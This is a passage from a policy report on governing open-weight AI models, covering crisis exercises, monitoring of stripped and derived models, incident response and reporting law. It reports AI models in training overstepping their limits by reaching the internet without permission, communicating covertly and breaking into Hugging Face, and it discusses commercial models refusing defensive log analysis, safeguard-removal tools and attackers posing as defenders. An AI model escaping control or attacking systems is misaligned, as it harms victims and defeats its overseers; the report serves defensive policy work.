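| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Ransomware closed two emergency departments 20 hours ago. Investigators need two weeks to establish whether an open model was involved | Has anyone's trigger been met? |
| 20 | One hospital's security team is renting the same model from a host to analyse the attack, because closed services refuse to read the attack code | Ask hosts to suspend the model anyway? |
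| 40 | An ally asks for technical details of the attack | Share them, and with whom else? |
| 50 | A reporter will publish in 20 minutes and asks what the government knew before the release | Who answers, and what should other hospitals do tonight? |

The first event in turn two reveals a fault in the trigger for responding to harm. The 72 hours start only when investigators confirm the open model's role, which takes two weeks, and until then nobody sends crews to patch systems at similar hospitals. It would be better to send the crews as soon as the emergency departments have been closed for 24 hours, and to require confirmation only before restricting the model.

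**Review (65 minutes).** The players look back at turn one and work out what they should have done a year earlier. Every gap they found gets an owner, a budget and a date.

Two notetakers should record the following for each decision:

- how long it took, and how much of that time went on arguing about whether there was a crisis
- who made it, and which legal power they cited
- what information the players asked for, and whether anyone had it
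- whom they had to contact, and how long the answer took
- what they wished they had prepared

Each player should also write down a recommendation before every discussion, so that the notes show whether people changed their minds because of an argument or because a senior colleague had spoken.

The organisers should repeat the exercise with new groups and change one fact each time, because a single script favours certain answers. A delay looks pointless if a rival always publishes within a month, and a release looks reckless if an attack always follows. In one version, no rival publishes for a year. In another, no serious attack follows, and turn two is about clinics and small companies that either benefit from the model or are still waiting for it.

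### What exercises cannot show

Table-top exercises have few players, and the organisers choose them. RAND Europe's three sessions involved a total of between 45 and 60 officials. In the four runs by Smith and colleagues, analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33 of the 50 places, and in one run only one of the 12 players was a current or former official. These groups' preferences may differ from those of a real Cabinet.

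The choice of players can also determine the conclusion. In Ottawa, the group that imagined the United States as the only owner of superintelligence debated its possible benefits. The group that imagined China in that position found none, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". They may be right, but a group from countries that rely on Chinese open models would probably have answered differently. Similarly, a group of security officials will think of many ways to misuse an open model but few reasons to publish one.

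Another limit is that events are scripted. After Russia invaded Ukraine, RAND compared the war with the assumptions in its earlier exercises about a Russian attack on the Baltic states. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) concludes that organisers must explain their assumptions to players and later readers so that people learn the right lessons. This matters for interpreting the growing worry in the 1995 exercises. Participants may have come to understand the threat better, or spending hours on a frightening story may have made it seem more likely.

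The main limitation of an exercise is that it does not test whether a measure would work. If players ask platforms to suspend a model, the facilitator decides how many comply and whether the attacks stop. The European officials thought that specific advice would be more useful than broad warnings. That is plausible, but the exercise did not test it, because no hospital received either. CSIS's *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways*, which draws on the Washington think tank's exercises on nuclear crises, says they were meant to inform discussion and help people understand how decisions get made, not to produce replicable, quantifiable results.

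Failure in an exercise is stronger evidence about a plan than success. If eight officials in one room can't work out who is authorised to call a hosting platform, they are unlikely to manage it at night from eight different buildings. Even if they do work it out in the exercise, the real call could still fail, so a ministry needs separate trials to test whether the plan's steps work in practice. For example, it could ask ten hospitals to install a harmless update as if it were an emergency fix, and count how many finish within 30 days.

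## Monitoring models after release

A downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer and works without an internet connection, so outsiders cannot observe it running on private hardware. Officials who want to know how people use open-weight models have to infer it from what people upload, what hosts notice, what testers find and what victims report.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models was finished in July 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, its drafters recognised that misuse is hard to monitor after an open release, and encouraged developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

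The table lists the available sources of information. None of them reaches someone who runs a small model at home and tells nobody.

| Source | Who can see it | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests of newly published models | Anyone with the weights and enough chips | What people actually do with the model |
| Download and variant counts | Hosting platforms, and researchers who collect their public pages | Copies shared elsewhere, and the purpose of a download |
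| Tracing variants to a base model | Platforms and researchers | Merged, distilled and disguised models |
| Watermarks | Whoever knows how to detect the mark | Anything from which a user has removed the mark |
| Cloud and hosted use | Companies that rent out chips or run models | Private machines, and hosts that don't look |
| Misuse of comparable closed models | Closed developers | Attackers who avoid closed services |
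| Reports from security agencies | Investigators | Attacks nobody notices, and often which model the attackers used |

### Tests of newly published models

Tests are the most reliable of these sources, partly because a tester can repeat a test a year later on the same weights. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 show that governments can start testing before a developer publishes the weights.

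Test results go out of date, though, even when the weights stay the same. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can become more capable after release. Users can let it compute for longer, build better software around it, or combine it with something the testers never had, such as classified data. By using more computing power at run time, researchers got a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights to perform about as well as o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A model that passes a test may therefore fail it later, so testers have to retest old models as well as test new ones.

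*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a safety test covers only one model, and that there is no mechanism for testing its variants before people use them. If someone removes the safeguards, the resulting model would fail the test the original passed.

### Counting downloads and variants

Hosting platforms record how often people download a model and which base model the uploader says it came from. For image models, they often show example pictures too. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), which deals with sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent, reports that researchers have used such records to study malicious models. Some developers also ask for contact details before a download, so they know who took a copy but not what that person did with it or whom they passed it to.

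*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by 10a Labs, gives the most detailed count of language models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. The team searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results. They found 3,471 models without safeguards and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Compression lets a model run on an ordinary laptop.

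People published about 89 models a month with their safeguards removed until November 2025, when a tool called Heretic made it possible to remove them with a single command. After that, the rate rose to about 338 a month.

Taking down the original model does little, because other accounts have made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each one. One account that had made 936 compressed copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but further copies of its models survive. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so an analyst who follows a handful of accounts can see a good part of what is becoming easy to run. The analyst would have to keep looking for new accounts, since nothing stops an account from moving to another site.

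10a Labs also looked for signs of use. On GitHub, where programmers share code, it found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a stripped model, and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began months before Heretic came out, so counting only uploads would have dated the change wrongly. It began around the time Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, made stripped models easy to install.

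These numbers are rough because nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, and the search left out private code and Chinese platforms such as ModelScope. An application on GitHub may have no users, so the count of 411 malicious applications doesn't measure how much harm they cause.

Monitoring is particularly weak when it covers only one platform. *Monet* (2026) counts image models made for harmful services on eight sites. The models averaged 8,801 downloads each overall, but only 699 on Hugging Face. Two of the sites hosted more than 200 such models and did not disclose how often they were downloaded.

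### Tracing variants to their base model

When testers find a dangerous flaw in a model, officials need to know which of its thousands of variants have the same flaw. They usually have to rely on what uploaders declare.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how far such declarations reach. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. They then took 1,916 original models whose licences restrict use on ethical grounds, for example by forbidding malware or surveillance, and traced 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. Each step is one modification, such as fine-tuning, compressing or merging.

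The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 35% would still show one after two steps and 7% after five.

The team also measured how often public records were sufficient to determine which restrictions, if any, applied to a model. They were sufficient for only 38% of models one step from the original. The share rose to about half at some of the next few steps, then fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. Xu and colleagues call seven steps the "governance horizon", the distance at which at least 80% of models lack the evidence an auditor would need.

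Openness alone does not explain the loss. The team ran a similar analysis on PyPI, the main library of Python software, using a score that starts at 1 for packages with a strict licence. The score fell to 0.42 after two steps but then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. A software package has to name the other packages it needs, whereas a fine-tuned model works even if its maker leaves its page blank.

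Platforms could fill in some of the missing licences. In simulations, copying missing licences from ancestor models did not move the horizon when platforms did it for fewer than half of the incomplete records, because many families have no ancestor with a clear licence. A rule that every model must have a declared licence, with restrictions assumed where there is no licence to inherit, worked better. It moved the horizon to an average of 8.5 steps when applied to half of the incomplete records, and 19.8 steps when applied to three quarters. Individual runs at three quarters ranged from 8 steps to more than 30.

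The study covers one platform at one point in time. Users may still be legally bound by a restriction that no longer appears on a model's page, and listing a restriction won't stop criminals. The figures probably overstate how well models can be monitored, because the researchers could trace only variants whose parent model was declared or easy to guess.

Researchers can also test whether one model descends from another by comparing their weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes little compute for two models but is impractical for a whole platform. Comparing every pair among 2.14 million models would take about 2.3 trillion tests. A monitoring team doesn't need to compare every pair. Comparing 1,000 new uploads a day with 200 important base models would take 200,000 tests a day, which looks more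 manageable. Current methods still struggle with models merged from several parents, distilled models (which share no weights with their source), and deliberate attempts to hide a model's origin.

### Watermarks

A watermark can identify either a model or the text and pictures it produces. Neither kind survives well once people have the weights. Some watermarks depend on the software that picks each word, which users can replace. Developers can build others into the weights, but Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, compression and merging made current watermarks undetectable.

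Developers do not appear to be trying very hard. The same paper examined the documentation of 16 well-known open models and model families, ten of them among the most downloaded of 2025 and six of them image or video generators. None mentioned any measure for tracing the model's origin. (Developers may have taken such measures without writing about them.)

Watermarks may still help against careless people, such as a student who passes off generated text as their own or a company that ignores a licence. A government should not count on them to trace a cyberattack.

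### What hosts, closed developers and investigators see

Most users of the largest open models access them through a company, and what it can see depends on the service it sells. A host that runs the model for its customers can read their requests and the model's answers. A company that only rents out machines normally sees who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but not what they run. Goemans and colleagues include cloud governance among the measures that should supplement pre-release testing.

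Even a host that reads everything can misjudge it. For example, the logs that Hugging Face's staff analysed after a break-in at the company would have looked to a host much like an attack. Some hosts also have little commercial reason to look. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai paid the maker of a popular family of stripped models to produce one for it, and sells access for $0.20 per million input tokens. Customers can also move to a host in another country if their current one starts asking questions.

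Developers of closed models have much better records of misuse than developers of open ones, so Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of closed models to infer what people do with similar open models. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code, and defenders could learn from it how someone might use an open model the same way. This method can help predict the kinds of misuse to expect, but not how common they are. Attackers who fear losing their accounts have the most reason to switch to open models, so a fall in abuse on closed services could mean that attackers have given up or that they have switched.

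Security agencies and police see the results of attacks, and if they seize a computer, they sometimes see the tools too. They are the only source in the table whose evidence starts from actual harm, but it arrives later than evidence from the other sources.

### The privacy objection

Many people run open models because no one monitors how they use them. Monitoring hosts and platforms reduces that privacy, and critics have several good arguments against it.

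People tell AI models very private things, for example in therapy apps. Removing names doesn't fully protect them, because the times and details of their activity can be enough to identify them. A government that can see who uses which model could also go after journalists or opponents. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns of censorship and political repression through controls built into chips. Records held by cloud companies pose the same danger. The paper also argues that restricting access alone pushes the problem into places that are harder to see and govern. Heavy monitoring could have the same effect.

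Scanning everyone's requests would also flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a host has a million customers, of whom 100 are criminals, and its scanner flags 90% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else. The scanner would flag 90 criminals and 9,999 innocent customers, so about 99% of the customers it flags would be innocent. A scanner with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would flag only about 100 innocent customers, but a host can't assume that accuracy when attackers and defenders send similar requests.

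Supporters of monitoring reply that customers of closed models already accept it, and that banks check their customers' identities without reading their letters. They can add that monitoring hosts does not cover private machines, so a hospital that runs a model in its own building can keep its records private. But a criminal with a suitable machine can avoid monitoring in the same way, so monitoring the hosts of small models would mostly affect law-abiding users.

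The objections are strong enough to rule out routine government access to what people type. They are much weaker against counts of downloads and bans, which identify nobody if each count covers a large enough group. They are also much weaker against identity checks on customers who rent enough chips to run a frontier model. Even those powers need limits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes public logs of every action, independent audits by civil society and an expiry date unless the powers are renewed. These limits would suit cloud monitoring too.

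### The 2024 US review and what came after it

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government leave weights unrestricted for now and build the capacity to notice if that became a mistake.

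Under the plan, the government would first collect evidence through research, audits and a list of specific risks with indicators for each. It would then evaluate the evidence against thresholds set in advance. If a model crossed a threshold, the government would act, for example by restricting access.

In NTIA's worked example about weapons, officials would track how much expertise a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help and how easily that person can buy the materials. If someone with a master's degree could do it using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it still took a doctorate and a heavily regulated supplier, the government would do nothing. The example is useful because it considers controls on more than model weights.

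The agency also wanted officials to measure the "policymaking runway", its term for how long open models lag behind closed ones. One group that commented on the study estimated the lag at about a year and a half, while AISI's 2026 estimate for hacking is four to seven months. The two figures measure different things, but a government that planned around the first would have prepared much too late for open models' hacking capabilities.

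NTIA also saw a weakness in its own advice, since evidence that justifies a restriction might appear only after someone has built or released the dangerous model.

Since then, governments have made the most visible progress on testing. CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain now test leading open models, and AISI measures how far they lag behind closed models in hacking. Groups outside government have done much of the other monitoring. Epoch AI keeps an index of cyber skills, 10a Labs counted models with their safeguards removed, and Xu and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, mapped the families of variants. But 10a Labs' data end in March 2026, the map dates from October 2025, and nobody has a duty to update either.

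Government oversight also has gaps. The reported exemption from the American pre-release review seems to cover the Chinese open models that many American companies use, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. Fewer than 30% also had relatively stable arrangements under a combined indicator for data governance, supply-chain security and oversight of open-source models.

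### What NIST found about monitoring in general

Monitoring is difficult even for organisations that run the AI system themselves. In March 2026 the US standards agency NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues, which draws on three workshops and 87 papers. The report divides monitoring into six kinds, covering whether a system still works, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with the system, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules and what wider effects it has.

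The participants reported problems with all six. They had no trusted standards for what to measure or how. Companies had few incentives to share information about incidents, and the criteria differed between public incident databases. Participants were unsure who should do the monitoring and who should act on the findings. They also worried about the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are easy to get. This is a real danger with open models, because download counts are public and victims are hard to find.

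Rao and colleagues treat open-weight models mainly as one barrier among many. One participant called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract", and others said that many organisations do not check whether people fine-tune models to produce child abuse images. The report covers open models only briefly because it is about monitoring a particular system. It deliberately leaves out the spread of models through society, which is most of the problem for open weights. A government that followed the report would still need a separate plan for open models.

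### A minimum public monitoring unit

The unit described here would suit a mid-sized country that wants its own evidence. It tests new models, follows what happens to them on public platforms, and collects what hosts and investigators are willing or obliged to share. All the numbers are estimates, meant as a starting point for a real budget.

**Tests and timing.** If nine developers each publish a model every three months, the unit has 36 models a year to test. It runs the standard tests on all of them and studies the eight or so most capable more closely.

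| When | Work |
| --- | --- |
| Before publication, if the developer agrees | Standard tests of hacking and biology |
| Within 3 days of publication | The same tests on the published weights, and a check of what the model refuses |
| Within 14 days, for the most capable models | Repeat the tests after fine-tuning the model to remove refusals and bring out dangerous skills |
| After 30 and 90 days | Count variants, stripped copies and applications built on them |
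| Every 6 months | Retest the best open models with the newest agent software and a bigger computing budget |

**Data agreements.** The unit needs four kinds:

- Hosting platforms supply download counts, declared base models and digital fingerprints of files they have removed, so that the unit can recognise the same files elsewhere. They supply no names.
- Companies that run open models report every quarter how many accounts they closed for serious misuse, and of which models. They give urgent warning of an attack in progress. The unit sees a customer's requests only with a court order.
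- Closed developers describe new kinds of misuse they have found, without customer data.
- The national cybersecurity agency passes on cases in which investigators have confirmed that attackers used an open model.

Foreign platforms may refuse to sign. The unit can still collect their public pages, as the academic researchers did, but it should say in its reports which platforms it could not cover.

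Twenty people could monitor models after release: eight testers, four data engineers, three analysts, two lawyers, two people who deal with hospitals and companies, and a director.

| Item | Assumption | Estimated cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 20 people at $200,000 each, including overheads | $4.0 million |
| Standard tests | 36 models at $10,000 each | $0.4 million |
| Tests after hostile fine-tuning | 8 models at $100,000 each | $0.8 million |
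| Secure computers, storage and an outside audit | Fixed sum | $0.8 million |
| **Total** | | **$6.0 million** |

The standard tests are the cheapest part. AISI's attempts with GLM-5.2 cost $46 each. At that price, ten attempts at each of three simulated networks come to about $1,400, so $10,000 leaves room for other tests and repeats. Salaries are the least certain figure. If the unit had to pay twice as much to compete with AI companies, the total would rise to $10 million. Hiring is also slow. A participant in the NIST workshops complained that months can pass before a new employee starts.

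A smaller country could spend far less. Published weights are the same everywhere, so it doesn't need to repeat tests that a trusted foreign institute has already done. It could keep the analysts, one lawyer and the two people who deal with hospitals and companies. At the same salaries, those six people would cost $1.2 million a year.

The monitoring unit sends test results the same day to the cybersecurity agency and to the officials who decide whether a trigger has been met. It gives hosting platforms the list of copies with their safeguards removed. If a model can exploit a hospital scanner, the unit first tells the scanner's maker and the hospitals that use it, and advises them on what to do until a fix is ready. The developer gets the full results and can point out errors but cannot delay a warning. Every quarter the unit publishes the lag, the counts and its mistakes, including models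 it rated as safe and later rated again. It leaves out working attack code and anything else that would help someone repeat a dangerous result.

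## Responding to incidents when a model cannot be recalled

When someone uses an open-weight model to attack a hospital, nobody can switch the model off. Responders have to focus instead on the hospital's systems, the companies that host copies of the model, and the people behind the attack. The steps are the same as for a hosted model, but the developer can do much less of the work.

| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
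| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Developer's logs and the victim's alarms | The victim's alarms, and sometimes a host's |
| Identify the model | Developer matches the attack to an account | Investigators use the victim's logs, host records and seized computers |
| Judge severity | Developer can check whether other accounts did the same | Responders have to assume that anyone with a copy can repeat the attack |
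| Warn | Developer can often see who else was a target | Authorities and software makers warn everyone with the same weakness |
| Contain | Developer suspends accounts, tightens filters or withdraws the model | Platforms remove listings, hosts suspend copies, defenders protect targets and police pursue offenders |
| Repair | Developer fixes the model, and victims fix their systems | Victims fix their systems, and the model stays as it was |
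| Learn | Developer's records show what happened | Investigators piece it together from what victims kept |

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of this sequence. The attackers were OpenAI's closed models, which were being tested with reduced safeguards. For about a week, Hugging Face's staff had to respond without knowing this. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

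| 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees models in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI's security staff deal with an outage the models caused and rebuild the affected server. Testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes what it knows. OpenAI asks whether it is among those affected |
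| 19 July | An alarm on OpenAI's own network starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learns that it already has, and realises that its own models were the attackers |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

### Detecting the attack and identifying the model

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several weak signals. Each of the first probes looked too minor to pass on to a person, according to an account by a co-author of the main post-mortem, published by SANS, a training organisation for security staff. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. A quick response matters more against AI agents. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the models did in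 hours what would take a skilled person weeks.

SANS recommends decoys, such as fake passwords and servers that no real employee would touch. AI agents can't easily tell them from real ones, so any contact with a decoy is a strong warning. A defender can set up decoys without knowing anything about the attacker's model.

OpenAI had its first warning in May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand what another team had seen. Besides collecting good evidence, a company needs a rule for who must be told about it.

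Identifying the model was harder than detecting the attack. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face suspected a leading AI company because the attack was so sophisticated. But it could not tell whether the attacker was using an open model or a closed one with its safeguards bypassed. On 20 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, still thought staff had caught the attack before "the initiating humans" became involved (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*), but no humans had initiated it.

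OpenAI's own investigation settled the matter. If the attacker had run an open-weight model on private machines, no developer would have had records to check, and Hugging Face might still not have an answer.

Responders should decide in advance how sure they need to be of a model's identity before taking each action. They can patch similar systems without knowing anything about the model. Asking hosts to suspend a model for a few days might require a probable identification, and a legal restriction should require a confirmed one. Identifying the exact variant matters mainly for takedowns, because a platform needs to know which files to remove.

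### Judging severity

Officials in the European table-top exercises wanted agreed thresholds for a crisis, and other fields have them. Mengesha points to the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard incident classes, which let countries interpret an event without arguing over terms, and to the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report certain outbreaks within a set time. AI incidents are harder to classify because they cross boundaries between fields. In one of Mengesha's examples, a cyberattack disables safety procedures in a biology laboratory, and it isn't obvious which agency's scale applies.

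A scale based on effects avoids some of this. Officials can ask what has stopped working and for how many people, how many others have the same weakness, and how soon somebody else could repeat the attack. With a hosted model, the developer can often block the method the same day, so a quick repeat may be unlikely. With an open-weight model, the timing depends on how fast others learn the method and how fast defenders fix the weakness.

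The damage so far is a poor guide to an incident's severity. An attack on one small clinic deserves a high rating if 500 others run the same unpatched software and the attacker's model is free to download.

Goemans and colleagues point out that extra computation can make up for some of a weaker model's shortcomings, so officials also shouldn't assume that only the best open models can repeat an attack.

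### Warning people without helping attackers

Hugging Face told all its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, although it did not yet know whether the attacker had taken any customer data. It was right not to wait, since replacing a token is a small nuisance and a delay could have caused serious harm.

OpenAI was able to warn other victims of the attack, whom Hugging Face could not have known about. According to OpenAI (2026), its models had also used four accounts on four other online services during the attack. The company said it would notify the owners of such services, and it told the software's maker about the flaws the models had exploited. If an unknown person had carried out the attack with a downloaded model, these other victims would have had to discover it themselves.

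Warnings can also inform attackers. Suppose researchers find a critical flaw in software that runs most websites, and word of it leaks before the fix is ready. Attackers with a capable model can start looking for the flaw at once, while website owners have no fix to install.

In that position, the owners would need a way to restrict their own sites at short notice, and would have to weigh the loss of service against the chance of a break-in. They would not need to know which model an attacker might use.

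Keeping a flaw secret gets harder as more people hear about it. If each organisation that gets advance notice has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten organisations, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. Software makers therefore have to first tell the people who can write the fix, then a small number of critical services that can protect themselves in the meantime, and everyone else when the fix is out. Hospitals will object to being left out of the second group, some with good reason.

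Keeping a software flaw secret only works until the fix is released, because attackers can work backwards from the fix to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. The software's maker should release instructions for temporary protection along with the fix, for organisations that can't install it right away.

### Containing the damage

OpenAI shut down the prototype that had led the attack, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. For published weights, the nearest equivalent is to ask platforms to delete the model's page.

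Deleting a model from its hosting site has limited effect because people may already have downloaded it. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* cites the security company ThreatDown, which counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers advertised them as free of guardrails. Together they had 22 million downloads in 30 days. That averages about 120 a day for each model, or about 370 in the 72 hours a takedown might take. The average is only a rough guide, because popular models are downloaded far more than the rest. Deletion is still worthwhile because it removes the copy that beginners' guides link to.

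Suspending copies that companies run for customers does more, at least for large models that few people can run themselves. But it can also cut off defenders who use those copies. A suspension would not have affected Hugging Face, which ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, but a smaller company would probably have rented it. Withdrawing closed models has the same drawback. Transformer reports that more than 80 security leaders opposed the US order that took Anthropic's models offline in June, arguing that it took tools away from defenders while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. A suspension should therefore exempt vetted incident responders and end after a few days unless an official renews it.

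Protecting the targets usually matters most. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose criminals are exploiting a flaw in software used by 30 hospitals, and each hospital has a 2% chance of being attacked on any day. Crews can patch three hospitals a day. Asking hosts to remove the model takes three days to have an effect and reduces the daily chance only to 1.5%, because some criminals have their own copies.

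| Response | Expected attacks in 10 days |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6.0 |
| Hosts suspend the model | 5.0 |
| Crews patch the hospitals | 3.3 |
| Both | 2.9 |

The crews prevent nearly three attacks, compared with one for the suspension. Suspension would do better if almost all criminals rented the model, so investigators should first try to find out whether they do. If no fix exists yet, hospitals can disconnect the vulnerable equipment, provided they have practised working without it.

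Police can still pursue the offenders, who need somewhere to run the model, a way to control stolen systems and usually a way to get paid. Each of these can leave records even when the model leaves none. But arrests take months, so they mainly help prevent later attacks.

### Repairing systems and learning from the incident

Hugging Face closed the entry point, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. According to SANS, it rebuilt so much because it could not distinguish leftover test code from real malware. AI attackers can leave a lot of misleading evidence by accident, and SANS concludes that rebuilding is better than trying to trace an attack path that the AI may have partly hallucinated.

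An organisation can only do this if it has clean copies, which should include copies of its own AI models. Forlini reports that the security company Sysdig found ransomware aimed specifically at trained models, which are expensive to replace and may have no backup.

OpenAI's repair in early July went wrong in a different way. Staff fixed the failed server and removed the exposed credentials, but testing resumed before they understood why the models had been using the server to communicate. By 8 July the models had found a new way to communicate. If OpenAI had paused the tests until someone had explained the first incident, the break-in three days later might not have happened.

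People learned a lot from this case because OpenAI had recorded the models' reasoning and messages. It published a technical report in August, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the models' behaviour separately. An anonymous criminal who uses an open-weight model will not publish a report, so after a serious attack a government would need investigators who can collect logs from several victims, compare them and publish the findings, much as air accident investigators do.

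### The dispute over GLM-5.2

The commercial models that refused to analyse the attack were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face says using GLM-5.2 instead let it do in hours what would usually take days. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, took the refusals as proof that American safeguards "actually impaired defensive security".

One objection to this account is that Hugging Face could have arranged access to less restricted models beforehand. Anthropic and OpenAI both had programmes that gave vetted defenders such access, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own only after the break-in. PromptArmor doubts that enrolment would have solved the problem, because Anthropic's programme covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable 5. But a less restricted Opus might have been enough for reading logs.

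In *The HuggingFace Hack*, Stephen Robinson of the security firm LRQA makes two other criticisms. He objects that Hugging Face sent data about a live incident to an outside provider, apparently without a clear contract, and he sees no evidence that ordinary forensic methods would have failed. The first criticism is fair, and Hugging Face now recommends keeping such data in-house. The second is true but matters less, because a delay of days gives an attacker more time to use stolen credentials.

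Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* rightly objects to descriptions of GLM-5.2 as a heroic defender. The model read the logs afterwards, but it did not stop the attack or identify the culprit. The case is good evidence that an open model can speed up an investigation, but it is no evidence that open models can stop an attack by a stronger closed model.

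Removing the filters for everyone would also help attackers. Aaj News' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) notes that attackers have got help from AI models by pretending to do defensive work. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted in the article, wants companies to replace blanket refusals with "controlled capability allocation", which in practice means checking who the customer is. Delangue objects that all defenders need strong models, "not just a few selected ones".

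A hospital or ministry can apply for trusted access and also test an open model on its own machines without waiting for the companies to settle this. SANS argues that a tested model is a real fallback, unlike a process for requesting exceptions, which seems right for an overnight crisis.

Cost is not much of an obstacle to the analysis. If each of the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log took 1,000 tokens, reading them all would cost about $75, even at the $4.40 per million tokens that GLM-5.2's hosts charged for output. Running the model in-house costs much more because it needs expensive hardware, but several hospitals could share a machine and keep their data off commercial services.

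### Who must report what, and how fast

Most AI laws put the duty to report on developers, while cybersecurity laws put it on the victims of attacks and the makers of vulnerable products.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
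| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | A state oversight office | 72 hours |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Operators of essential and important services | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report within a month of that |
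| EU's Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules from 11 September 2026 | Makers of digital products with a flaw that attackers are exploiting | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report 14 days after a fix is available |
| China's incident-reporting measures, from November 2025 | Network operators, after larger incidents | Internet regulator, or the police and sector authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

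The EU code gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act also requires developers that did not sign it to report serious incidents. From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

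SB 53 uses a narrower definition. A developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, if either causes death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls must be reported if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

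Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, and the reported damage was far below $1 billion, so only the rule about deception could have applied in California. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that a hacking test is a special case. The EU code's five-day limit for reporting serious breaches fits better, but lawyers could also dispute whether it applies, because the main attacker was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

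Deadlines under the EU code run from when a developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. An open-weight developer might never learn that its model was involved, and then no deadline would take effect.

### When nobody knows who modified the model

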